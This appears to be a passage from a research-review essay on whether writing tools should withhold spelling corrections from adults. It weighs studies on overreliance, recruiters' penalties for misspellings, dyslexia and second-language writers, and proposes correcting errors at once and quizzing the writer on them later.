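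A 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues may help explain the conflict. According to de Jong's summary in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), people engaged with the forcing design when they felt able to work out the answer and relied on the AI when they didn't. Writers might similarly make a real second try at a word they half remember, but wait for the answer when they don't know the word.

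Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for writing in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people AI drafts for five work tasks, along with the AI's plan for producing each draft. Three of the tasks contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth had to do neither.

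People asked to examine assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those asked to consider changes accepted them most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The experiment therefore suggests that the choice of question matters, but it doesn't show that asking a question is better than asking none. In a further analysis that adjusted for personal traits, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions. But in that analysis people also did better on the flawed drafts, while the raw results show the opposite, so its scale may be reversed.

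Users rated the questions about changes as more helpful, although people who answered them caught fewer errors. A company that chose between the two kinds of question by asking its customers would have picked the less effective one.

None of these experiments involved a spell checker. They measured whether people rejected bad advice while they still had the tool, so they don't show whether people managed better once it was gone. For proofreading, the nearest equivalent would be to hide all underlines until the writer has reread the text. During that first reading, the writer couldn't take a missing underline as a sign that a word was correct. Early spell checkers worked much like this, running only after the writer had finished a draft. Nobody seems to have tested whether the delay makes people proofread more carefully or whether they would just skip to the underlines.

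### Measuring reliance when no answer is wrong

Researchers can count how often people accept a wrong correction such as "defiantly", but a suggested paragraph usually has no single right answer. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) therefore measure how closely people's writing resembles the AI's. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and do two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline with key points for the creative task.

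They also compared the suggestions with the work of people who hadn't seen them, to measure how much resemblance would occur anyway. Seeing the complete answer increased the overlap in vocabulary from 0.104 to 0.128, on a scale where 1 means that two texts use exactly the same words. Seeing the outline increased it only from 0.082 to 0.087, which could easily be chance. People seem to have taken less from the outline, but they were also doing a different task, so a fair comparison would give both kinds of help with both tasks.

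Welzel and Vincent call this reuse "adoption" rather than overreliance. All the AI's suggestions in their study were accurate, so borrowing from them may have been sensible. Their measure can show that people used the AI's words, but not whether they trusted it too much or could have written the answer alone.

Counting shared words can also miss the AI's influence. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with an AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. The AI suggested opinionated text about social media whenever the writer paused, typically for two seconds. Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, then built on it. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if the AI had suggested it, even after the researchers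 accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

Some of that link may run the other way, because the AI based its suggestions on what the person had already written. Someone already heading towards the subject of loneliness would be more likely to get a suggestion about it. But the interviews support the idea that timing matters. They give a reason to withhold suggestions until the writer asks for them, but that reason doesn't apply to spelling, because correcting a misspelled word doesn't change the writer's opinions.

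#### Asking for less help

A tool can teach people to ask for less help instead of withholding it from everyone. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an add-on that checks a student's question before it goes to a chatbot. If the student hasn't said which concept they're stuck on and what kind of help they want, the add-on suggests options, such as a hint or an example instead of the full answer.

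Forty college students learned web programming with a chatbot, half of them with the add-on. All had first received some training in asking good questions. By the second task, 65% of the questions drafted by students with the add-on were already specific before it intervened, compared with 34% for the others. A week later, they also remembered more of the programming. Their questions were still somewhat more specific (44% compared with 32%), but fewer students came back and the difference was not significant.

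But the students did not reliably get less help. The chatbot often gave more than they asked for, and one student complained that asking for a hint or an example could bring the full answer. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of replies that stuck to one concept and a suitable kind of help. The add-on changed what students asked for more than what they received. The experiment didn't test whether they could program without a chatbot.

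### Will people put up with it?

One objection to withholding corrections is that people will turn the feature off or use another tool. There is little direct evidence on this. Students who used the add-on in the programming experiment could skip its template, but did so for only 8% of their questions, and most did not find it very distracting. However, they were taking part in a study of that feature, and some complained. One said, "Sometimes I just want a quick syntax question answered." Another thought it "rather useless" for people who already knew the subject.

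Welzel and Vincent told the 54 people they recruited not to use any outside AI, but had to exclude seven who used external tools anyway. Those seven were doing paid work online and may have wanted to finish quickly, as many people who write for a living do. If about one in eight people broke an explicit rule during a single session, we can't expect everyone to comply when a tool merely encourages them to try first.

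On the other hand, people often leave a feature on even when they dislike it. Kneifel, Spaeth and Stuerzlinger found in *Effects of Personality Type on Trust in Autocorrect and Preferences Misc* that participants were about evenly divided on whether they trusted autocorrect, and that half of those who distrusted it still had it on. This suggests that people might keep a default setting even if it irritates them a fair amount. But autocorrect saves effort most of the time, while a tool that makes people retype words would require extra effort every time, so they might be more likely to turn it off.

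*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* treats such choices as a trade-off between effort and benefit. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it depended on how hard the task was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn. If the same holds for writing, a tool could make people more careful by making its work easier to check. For example, a phone that briefly showed "definately → defiantly" would let the writer catch the wrong correction at a glance, without withholding corrections.

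Employers may be less patient than users with a slower tool. De Jong points out that if a rival tool gives the same help without the friction, organisations will feel pressure to choose it. People who keep the slower tool may learn to click through its prompts without thinking, as they do with repeated security warnings. Or they may think carefully only when prompted, which makes the prompt another thing they depend on. Almost all the experiments on forcing lasted a single session, so they can't show how often either happens.

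Researchers could test this by randomly assigning adults to a keyboard that corrects at once or one that makes them try first, and following them for several months. They would need to record who turned the feature off and keep those people in the analysis. Otherwise, the try-first group would shrink to people who enjoy the effort, and making people try first would look more effective than it is. At the end, everyone could proofread one text with a tool that makes a few bad suggestions and another without a tool.

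Such a trial might well find that an optional try-first mode appeals mostly to people who already check their work, since those who trust the software too much see the least reason to turn it on.

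## Where does the comparison with the spelling classroom fail for adults?

A school can require pupils to try a word before they see the answer, and a pupil who writes "sine" for "sign" loses nothing by getting it wrong. But an adult who types "accomodate" in a job application is writing to a stranger. Nobody goes over the text with them afterwards, and they never asked to be taught spelling.

### Writing to learn and writing to be read

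The text in a spelling lesson is only practice, so the teacher can leave an error in it for as long as that helps the student learn. Adults mostly write text that someone else has to read, and if a tool withholds a correction, the error may reach that reader.

This difference depends more on the purpose of the writing than on age. *Dynamic Written Corrective Feedback among Graduate Students* (Eckstein, Sims and Rohm, 2020) describes a method in which students write a short piece every day and teachers mark the errors, mostly without correcting them. It reports that numerous studies have linked the method to fewer language errors among college writers. Those students are adults, but they write the pieces to improve, and a teacher repeatedly reviews their work.

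Young children also have more to gain from each word they learn to spell. The spelling specialist Richard Gentry says in Heubeck (2025), *Spellcheck Won't Cut It. Here's Why Kids Need Spelling Instruction*, that spelling "kickstarts the process of reading and writing". An adult who learns how many m's are in "accommodate" can already read, so they gain only the spelling of that word.

Teachers can withhold a correct spelling because they can return to it in a later lesson. American elementary teachers spend almost 90 minutes a week on spelling, according to a survey that Pan and colleagues cite. A tool that only flags errors provides no later lesson, so if the writer can't fix the word and sends the document anyway, the reader gets the error and the writer still doesn't know the spelling.

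A teacher also chooses which words to teach, whereas a tool can only respond to the errors an adult happens to make. Many of those errors are slips in words the adult already knows how to spell, so withholding the correction teaches nothing, and the uncorrected slip can still do harm. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* reports that even typing errors lead readers to think less of the writer's ability and to trust the text less.

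The words an adult doesn't know how to spell may each come up only once or twice a year, whereas a pupil using the *Horn-Ashbaugh Speller* would have written a missed word from memory more times than that by the second day.

Adults can also decide that they don't want to practise spelling, and they may be right. Schools decide for children partly because a seven-year-old can't judge which spellings will matter later. Adults have a fair idea of how often they write by hand and how much a misspelling would embarrass them. A company that withheld corrections by default would overrule that judgement for people who only wanted to write an email.

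### What a misspelling costs

Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023), in *Costly mistakes*, asked 445 recruiters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to judge three fictitious graduate résumés each. Each résumé had zero, two or five spelling errors, such as *vollybal* for *volleybal*. Recruiters rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they would invite the applicant to an interview. Two errors lowered the rating by 0.73 points, about as much as volunteering raised it, and five errors lowered it by 1.85. The researchers treat these as drops of 7.3 and 18.5 percentage points in the chance of an interview.

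Recruiters' impressions of the applicants explained about half of the penalty. The belief that people who misspell words have weaker mental abilities accounted for 32% of the penalty, lower perceived conscientiousness for 12%, and weaker perceived interpersonal skills for 9%. Five errors hurt applicants more when the job required less education. Sterkens and colleagues suggest that recruiters already take a degree as evidence of intelligence, so the errors matter less for applicants who have one.

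The true penalty is probably smaller than these figures. The recruiters weren't filling real jobs, and the researchers kept only recruiters who said afterwards that the applicants had differed in their care with language. This excluded recruiters who never noticed the errors and so presumably didn't penalize anyone for them.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a field experiment on 480,948 people who joined an online job marketplace in the summer of 2021. A randomly chosen half got visible correction from a tool that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested fixes. The weakest writers' writing improved most. People given the tool were 8% more likely than the others to find work within a month, and those who did earned 10% more per hour.

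The tool also suggested changes to grammar, word choice and tone, so spelling accounts for an unknown share of the gain. But the experiment is evidence against one argument for withholding help, that employers learn something they need to know from unaided writing. Employers were no less satisfied with people who had used the tool, so they apparently lost nothing by not seeing how those people wrote without it.

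The social meaning of a typo may be changing. *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, as saying that a typo "maybe signals that you actually do care", because it suggests that a person wrote the message. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) reports that some writers now add errors so that readers won't think AI wrote their work. These observations don't measure how readers respond, and a typo that charms a friend could still annoy a recruiter. Writers also have to recognize an error to leave it in on purpose.

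### What an interruption costs

A pupil doing a spelling exercise has little else to think about, but an adult in the middle of a sentence is also trying to remember the rest of it. Writers tend to produce text in bursts between pauses. Ranalli and Yamashita (2022), in *Automated written corrective feedback*, compared the length of these bursts with the time a tool took to mark an error. They recorded 20 university students writing in English as a second language, once with Word's checker and once with Grammarly.

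Word marked nearly nine out of ten errors where the student was typing, while Grammarly did so for only 21%. The rest of Grammarly's marks appeared after an average delay of 17.45 seconds, in text that the student had already moved on from. A burst of writing lasted 11.63 seconds on average. The delay arose partly because Grammarly sent the text to remote servers and had to wait for the end of a sentence to run some checks.

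Ranalli and Yamashita infer that late marks could distract writers, but they didn't ask the students whether the marks distracted them or measure any effect on their essays. They cite an experiment by Van Waes and colleagues (2010) that makes the inference plausible. Participants had to finish a sentence that already contained an error, and about 90% of the time they finished it before fixing the error. They seem to have been afraid of losing the words they had in mind.

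If so, writers whose tool demanded a second try at "accommodate" in mid-sentence would either put it off or stop and risk forgetting how the sentence was going to end. Ranalli and Yamashita also mention a proposal that learners can best compare their own version with the right one within about 40 seconds. Grammarly's average delay is shorter than that, so the same delay might suit a grammar exercise but still disrupt someone writing a report.

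### Writers with dyslexia and second-language writers

Withholding correction harms some people far more than others. O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia*, had 18 students with dyslexia and 18 without write two 15-minute essays, one of them with Word's spell checker on. Without the checker, the students with dyslexia misspelled 4.35% of their words, or about 13 words in a short essay, and the others misspelled 0.82%. With it, both groups left almost no misspellings (0.03% and 0.17%).

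Students with dyslexia used the wrong real word more often with the checker on, in 0.98% of words compared with 0.39%, probably because they sometimes picked the wrong suggestion from the menu. One wrote "mental arrhythmia", apparently meaning "mental arithmetic". A tool that only flagged errors would prevent that mistake, but the student would have to correct a dozen other words without suggestions.

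Older research with children suggests that people may correct far fewer errors when they have to look words up themselves. In a 1996 study that O'Rourke and colleagues describe, American pupils with learning disabilities corrected 37% of their spelling errors with a spell checker but only 9% with a printed dictionary, which also took more effort to use.

*Confronting Lexical Choice and Error Distribution in Written French* notes that adults with dyslexia still have problems with writing despite remedial teaching, and cites a proposal that dyslexia impairs the detection of errors. If so, a tool that didn't even flag errors would leave these writers to find mistakes they have trouble detecting. If the tool flags a misspelling but withholds the correction, they may choose another word instead. According to *French Students with Dyslexia Facing the Punctuation System*, some studies find that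 students with dyslexia avoid words they can't spell. Someone who changes "accommodate" to "hold" has a correct sentence but hasn't learned that "accommodate" has two m's, and an essay written this way could be much plainer than the writer intended.

Silent correction may help writers with dyslexia think about what they are writing. In *The Effects of Automatic Spelling Correction Software on Understanding and Comprehension* (Hiscox, Leonavičiūtė and Humby, 2014), 49 students in Cardiff typed out dictated passages from crime novels and answered questions about them hours later. The 22 students with dyslexia did better when software silently corrected their spelling than when they had to correct it themselves with Word's checker. The other students showed no significant difference.

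On the comprehension questions, though, the students with dyslexia did about as well when the researchers told them to ignore spelling as when software corrected it. The benefit seems to come from not having to deal with spelling while listening, whether or not the software fixes it. Saving corrections for later might give the same relief, as long as something fixes the text in the end.

Second-language writers' misspellings are also harder for software to correct. Ranalli and Yamashita explain that native speakers usually get one letter wrong, while learners often make larger errors. In essays by international students, Word supplied the right spelling for 78% of misspellings that were one change away from it, but for only 33% of the others. Grammarly's rates were 92% and 58%. Learners who are furthest from the right spelling are the least likely to get it from a tool, and they would also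 find it hardest to work out from a flag alone. Some adults with dyslexia also write in a second language. In *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language*, the spelling error rate was 8.51% for adults with dyslexia and 2.59% for the comparison group.

#### Universities that withhold

Some universities already apply a version of the classroom rule to adults. John Harbord, a writing adviser at Maastricht University, describes the usual ethical advice for people who proofread theses as "flagging not fixing" (Harbord, *What student use of Grammarly tells us about writing support*). Approved proofreaders are expensive, so students without much money ask a friend or use a chatbot, and both will usually fix the text. The university has some way to detect the chatbot's edits but not the friend's. One student who had polished her sentences with Grammarly had to defend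 her thesis before a committee.

Harbord thinks universities should instead expect less perfect English, especially from undergraduates. In his experience, supervisors often complain about grammar when the real problem is that the student hasn't decided what to say. He is drawing on students he has met, not a survey, but the unfairness he points to would arise almost anywhere, since a rule against fixing does most harm to people who have nobody else to ask.

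Exams are a clearer case of withholding correction without teaching. O'Rourke and colleagues report that many British universities ban spell checkers in exams, even for students with dyslexia, and ask examiners to ignore those students' errors instead. The students aren't shown the correct spellings afterwards, so they lose the spell checker's help without learning from their mistakes.

### Is adult spelling still worth the effort?

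Pan and colleagues think spelling matters as much as ever. They cite a 2013 survey in which 43% of recruiters said spelling errors were reason enough to immediately reject an application. Misspellings also put customers off and lower readers' opinion of a writer. Readers even blame the writer when they know the writer had a spell checker. Some studies found that spell checkers handled at most about 80% of errors, so Pan and colleagues argue that nobody should leave spelling entirely to software.

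Most of this supports having correct text, which software can supply. A recruiter who reads "accommodate" can't tell whether the writer or the software spelled it correctly. The results from O'Rourke's students also weaken the argument. Without the spell checker, students who scored worse on a spelling test left more misspellings in their essays, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.65. With the checker on, test scores were no longer significantly related to misspellings. The 80% limit also comes from studies done between the mid-1990s and 2001.

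The opposing view is that writers should leave spelling to software and give their attention to content. Pan and colleagues quote a professor of educational technology who said in 2013, "my phone corrects my spelling". It is plausible that this helps slow or anxious spellers concentrate on content, but there is little evidence that it improves writing. In O'Rourke's study, raters judged the essays after all the spelling had been corrected and found no significant difference in quality between those written with the checker and those written without it.

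Spelling skill still has some value to an adult with a good tool, because someone has to notice when "arrhythmia" is the wrong word. In the Lunsfords' 2008 count of errors in students' essays, wrong words such as "brake" for "break" had overtaken misspellings as the most common mistake, and the overall error rate had risen slightly, from 2.26 per 100 words in 1988 to 2.45. Newer software that checks each word against the whole sentence should catch more wrong words, but probably not all. People also still write by hand on forms and whiteboards, and some like being able to spell.

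The evidence that spelling lessons improve other skills is weaker. Pan and colleagues report a meta-analysis of six studies in which the lessons improved pupils' writing slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. They also note that many skilled readers are poor spellers, so an adult who forgets some spellings need not worry that their reading will suffer.

On balance, giving up part of the skill seems reasonable. Catching a wrong suggestion mainly requires recognising the right word, so an adult who can spell the words they use every week and recognise the rest loses little by letting software spell "accommodate". It is less reasonable for someone who often writes by hand or can't tell when a suggestion is wrong.

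### Correcting now and practising later

If the text has to be right today and the writer also wants to learn, a tool can handle correction and teaching separately. Pupils using the *Speller* kept a notebook of the words they had misspelled, both on tests and in their own writing. Software could keep that notebook automatically and turn it into short quizzes. For "The hall can accomodate ninety guests", the steps might be as follows.

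1. The tool corrects the word at once and shows the change, so the email can go out.
2. It saves "accomodate", along with the word the writer meant, in a private log on the device. To filter out slips, it adds a word to the quiz only if the writer has made the same error at least twice and in at least half of their uses of the word. This adapts the rule that Blázquez-Carretero used to pick out knowledge errors in learners' essays.
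3. A few days later, at a time the writer has chosen, the tool plays the word aloud and shows the sentence with a gap. The writer types the word from memory.
4. The tool immediately shows "accommodate" beside the attempt, and the writer repairs any wrong letters by hand.
5. It asks again after a week and after a month, and drops the word once the writer has got it right several times. If the error turns up again in ordinary writing, the word goes back on the list.

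This avoids most of the problems with the classroom comparison. The reader gets correct text, the writer always gets the answer, and rare words come up often enough to practise. Unlike ignoring a flag, skipping the quizzes doesn't leave errors in the writer's emails. The log would miss words that people avoid, and words they accept from a predictive keyboard before making a mistake. If "accommodate" comes up only twice a year, the log might also take a year to identify the error, unless the writer could add the word by hand.

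#### What it might cost in time

Suppose someone writes 1,000 words a day on 250 days a year and misspells words as often as O'Rourke's students did without a spell checker. The table compares the quiz with a tool that makes this writer try again at every misspelling. The figures are illustrative, because only the error rates come from the experiment and the rest are assumptions.

| | Writer without dyslexia | Writer with dyslexia |
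|---|---|---|
| Misspellings a year | 2,050 (0.82% of words) | 10,875 (4.35% of words) |
| Trying again each time, at 5 extra seconds | 2 hours 51 minutes | 15 hours 6 minutes |
| Words in the quiz | 40 | 200 |
| Quizzes, at 5 recalls per word and 15 seconds each | 50 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |

For the first writer, the quiz takes about a minute a week. That is less time than trying again takes, because the quiz leaves out slips and doesn't repeat a word every time the writer gets it wrong. This holds under fairly large changes in the assumptions. If each recall took 30 seconds, the quiz would still take less time than the second tries. The second tries would take less time than the original quiz only if each took less than about a second and a half. The writer with dyslexia would probably want a weekly limit, since four hours a year is a lot to spend on a difficulty that practice may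 not remove.

Under the same assumptions, the words most worth practising are the ones a person writes often. Recalling a word five times takes 75 seconds. If knowing the word saves the two seconds it takes to click on a correction, the writer recovers that time in about 19 years for a word that comes up twice a year, and in less than five months for one that comes up twice a week. Autocorrect requires no click, so practising saves no time. The quiz should therefore start with a person's most frequent errors and leave "accommodate" until later, unless the writer especially wants to learn it.

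#### Which parts have evidence behind them

Some of these steps have better support than others. The experiments on spelling tools support showing the correction and, more tentatively, having the writer repair the word by hand. Classroom experiments support self-testing with the answer shown afterwards, and research on many other materials supports spreading practice over time. The rule for spotting knowledge errors has weaker support, because Blázquez-Carretero applied it to a large collection of learners' essays, not to one person's typing.

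None of those experiments combined the steps or quizzed adults on errors from their own emails, so they don't show whether someone who types "accommodate" correctly in a quiz on Sunday will also do so in a hurried message on Thursday. They also don't show how many adults would keep doing the quizzes after the first few weeks. Answering both questions would require a trial lasting months.
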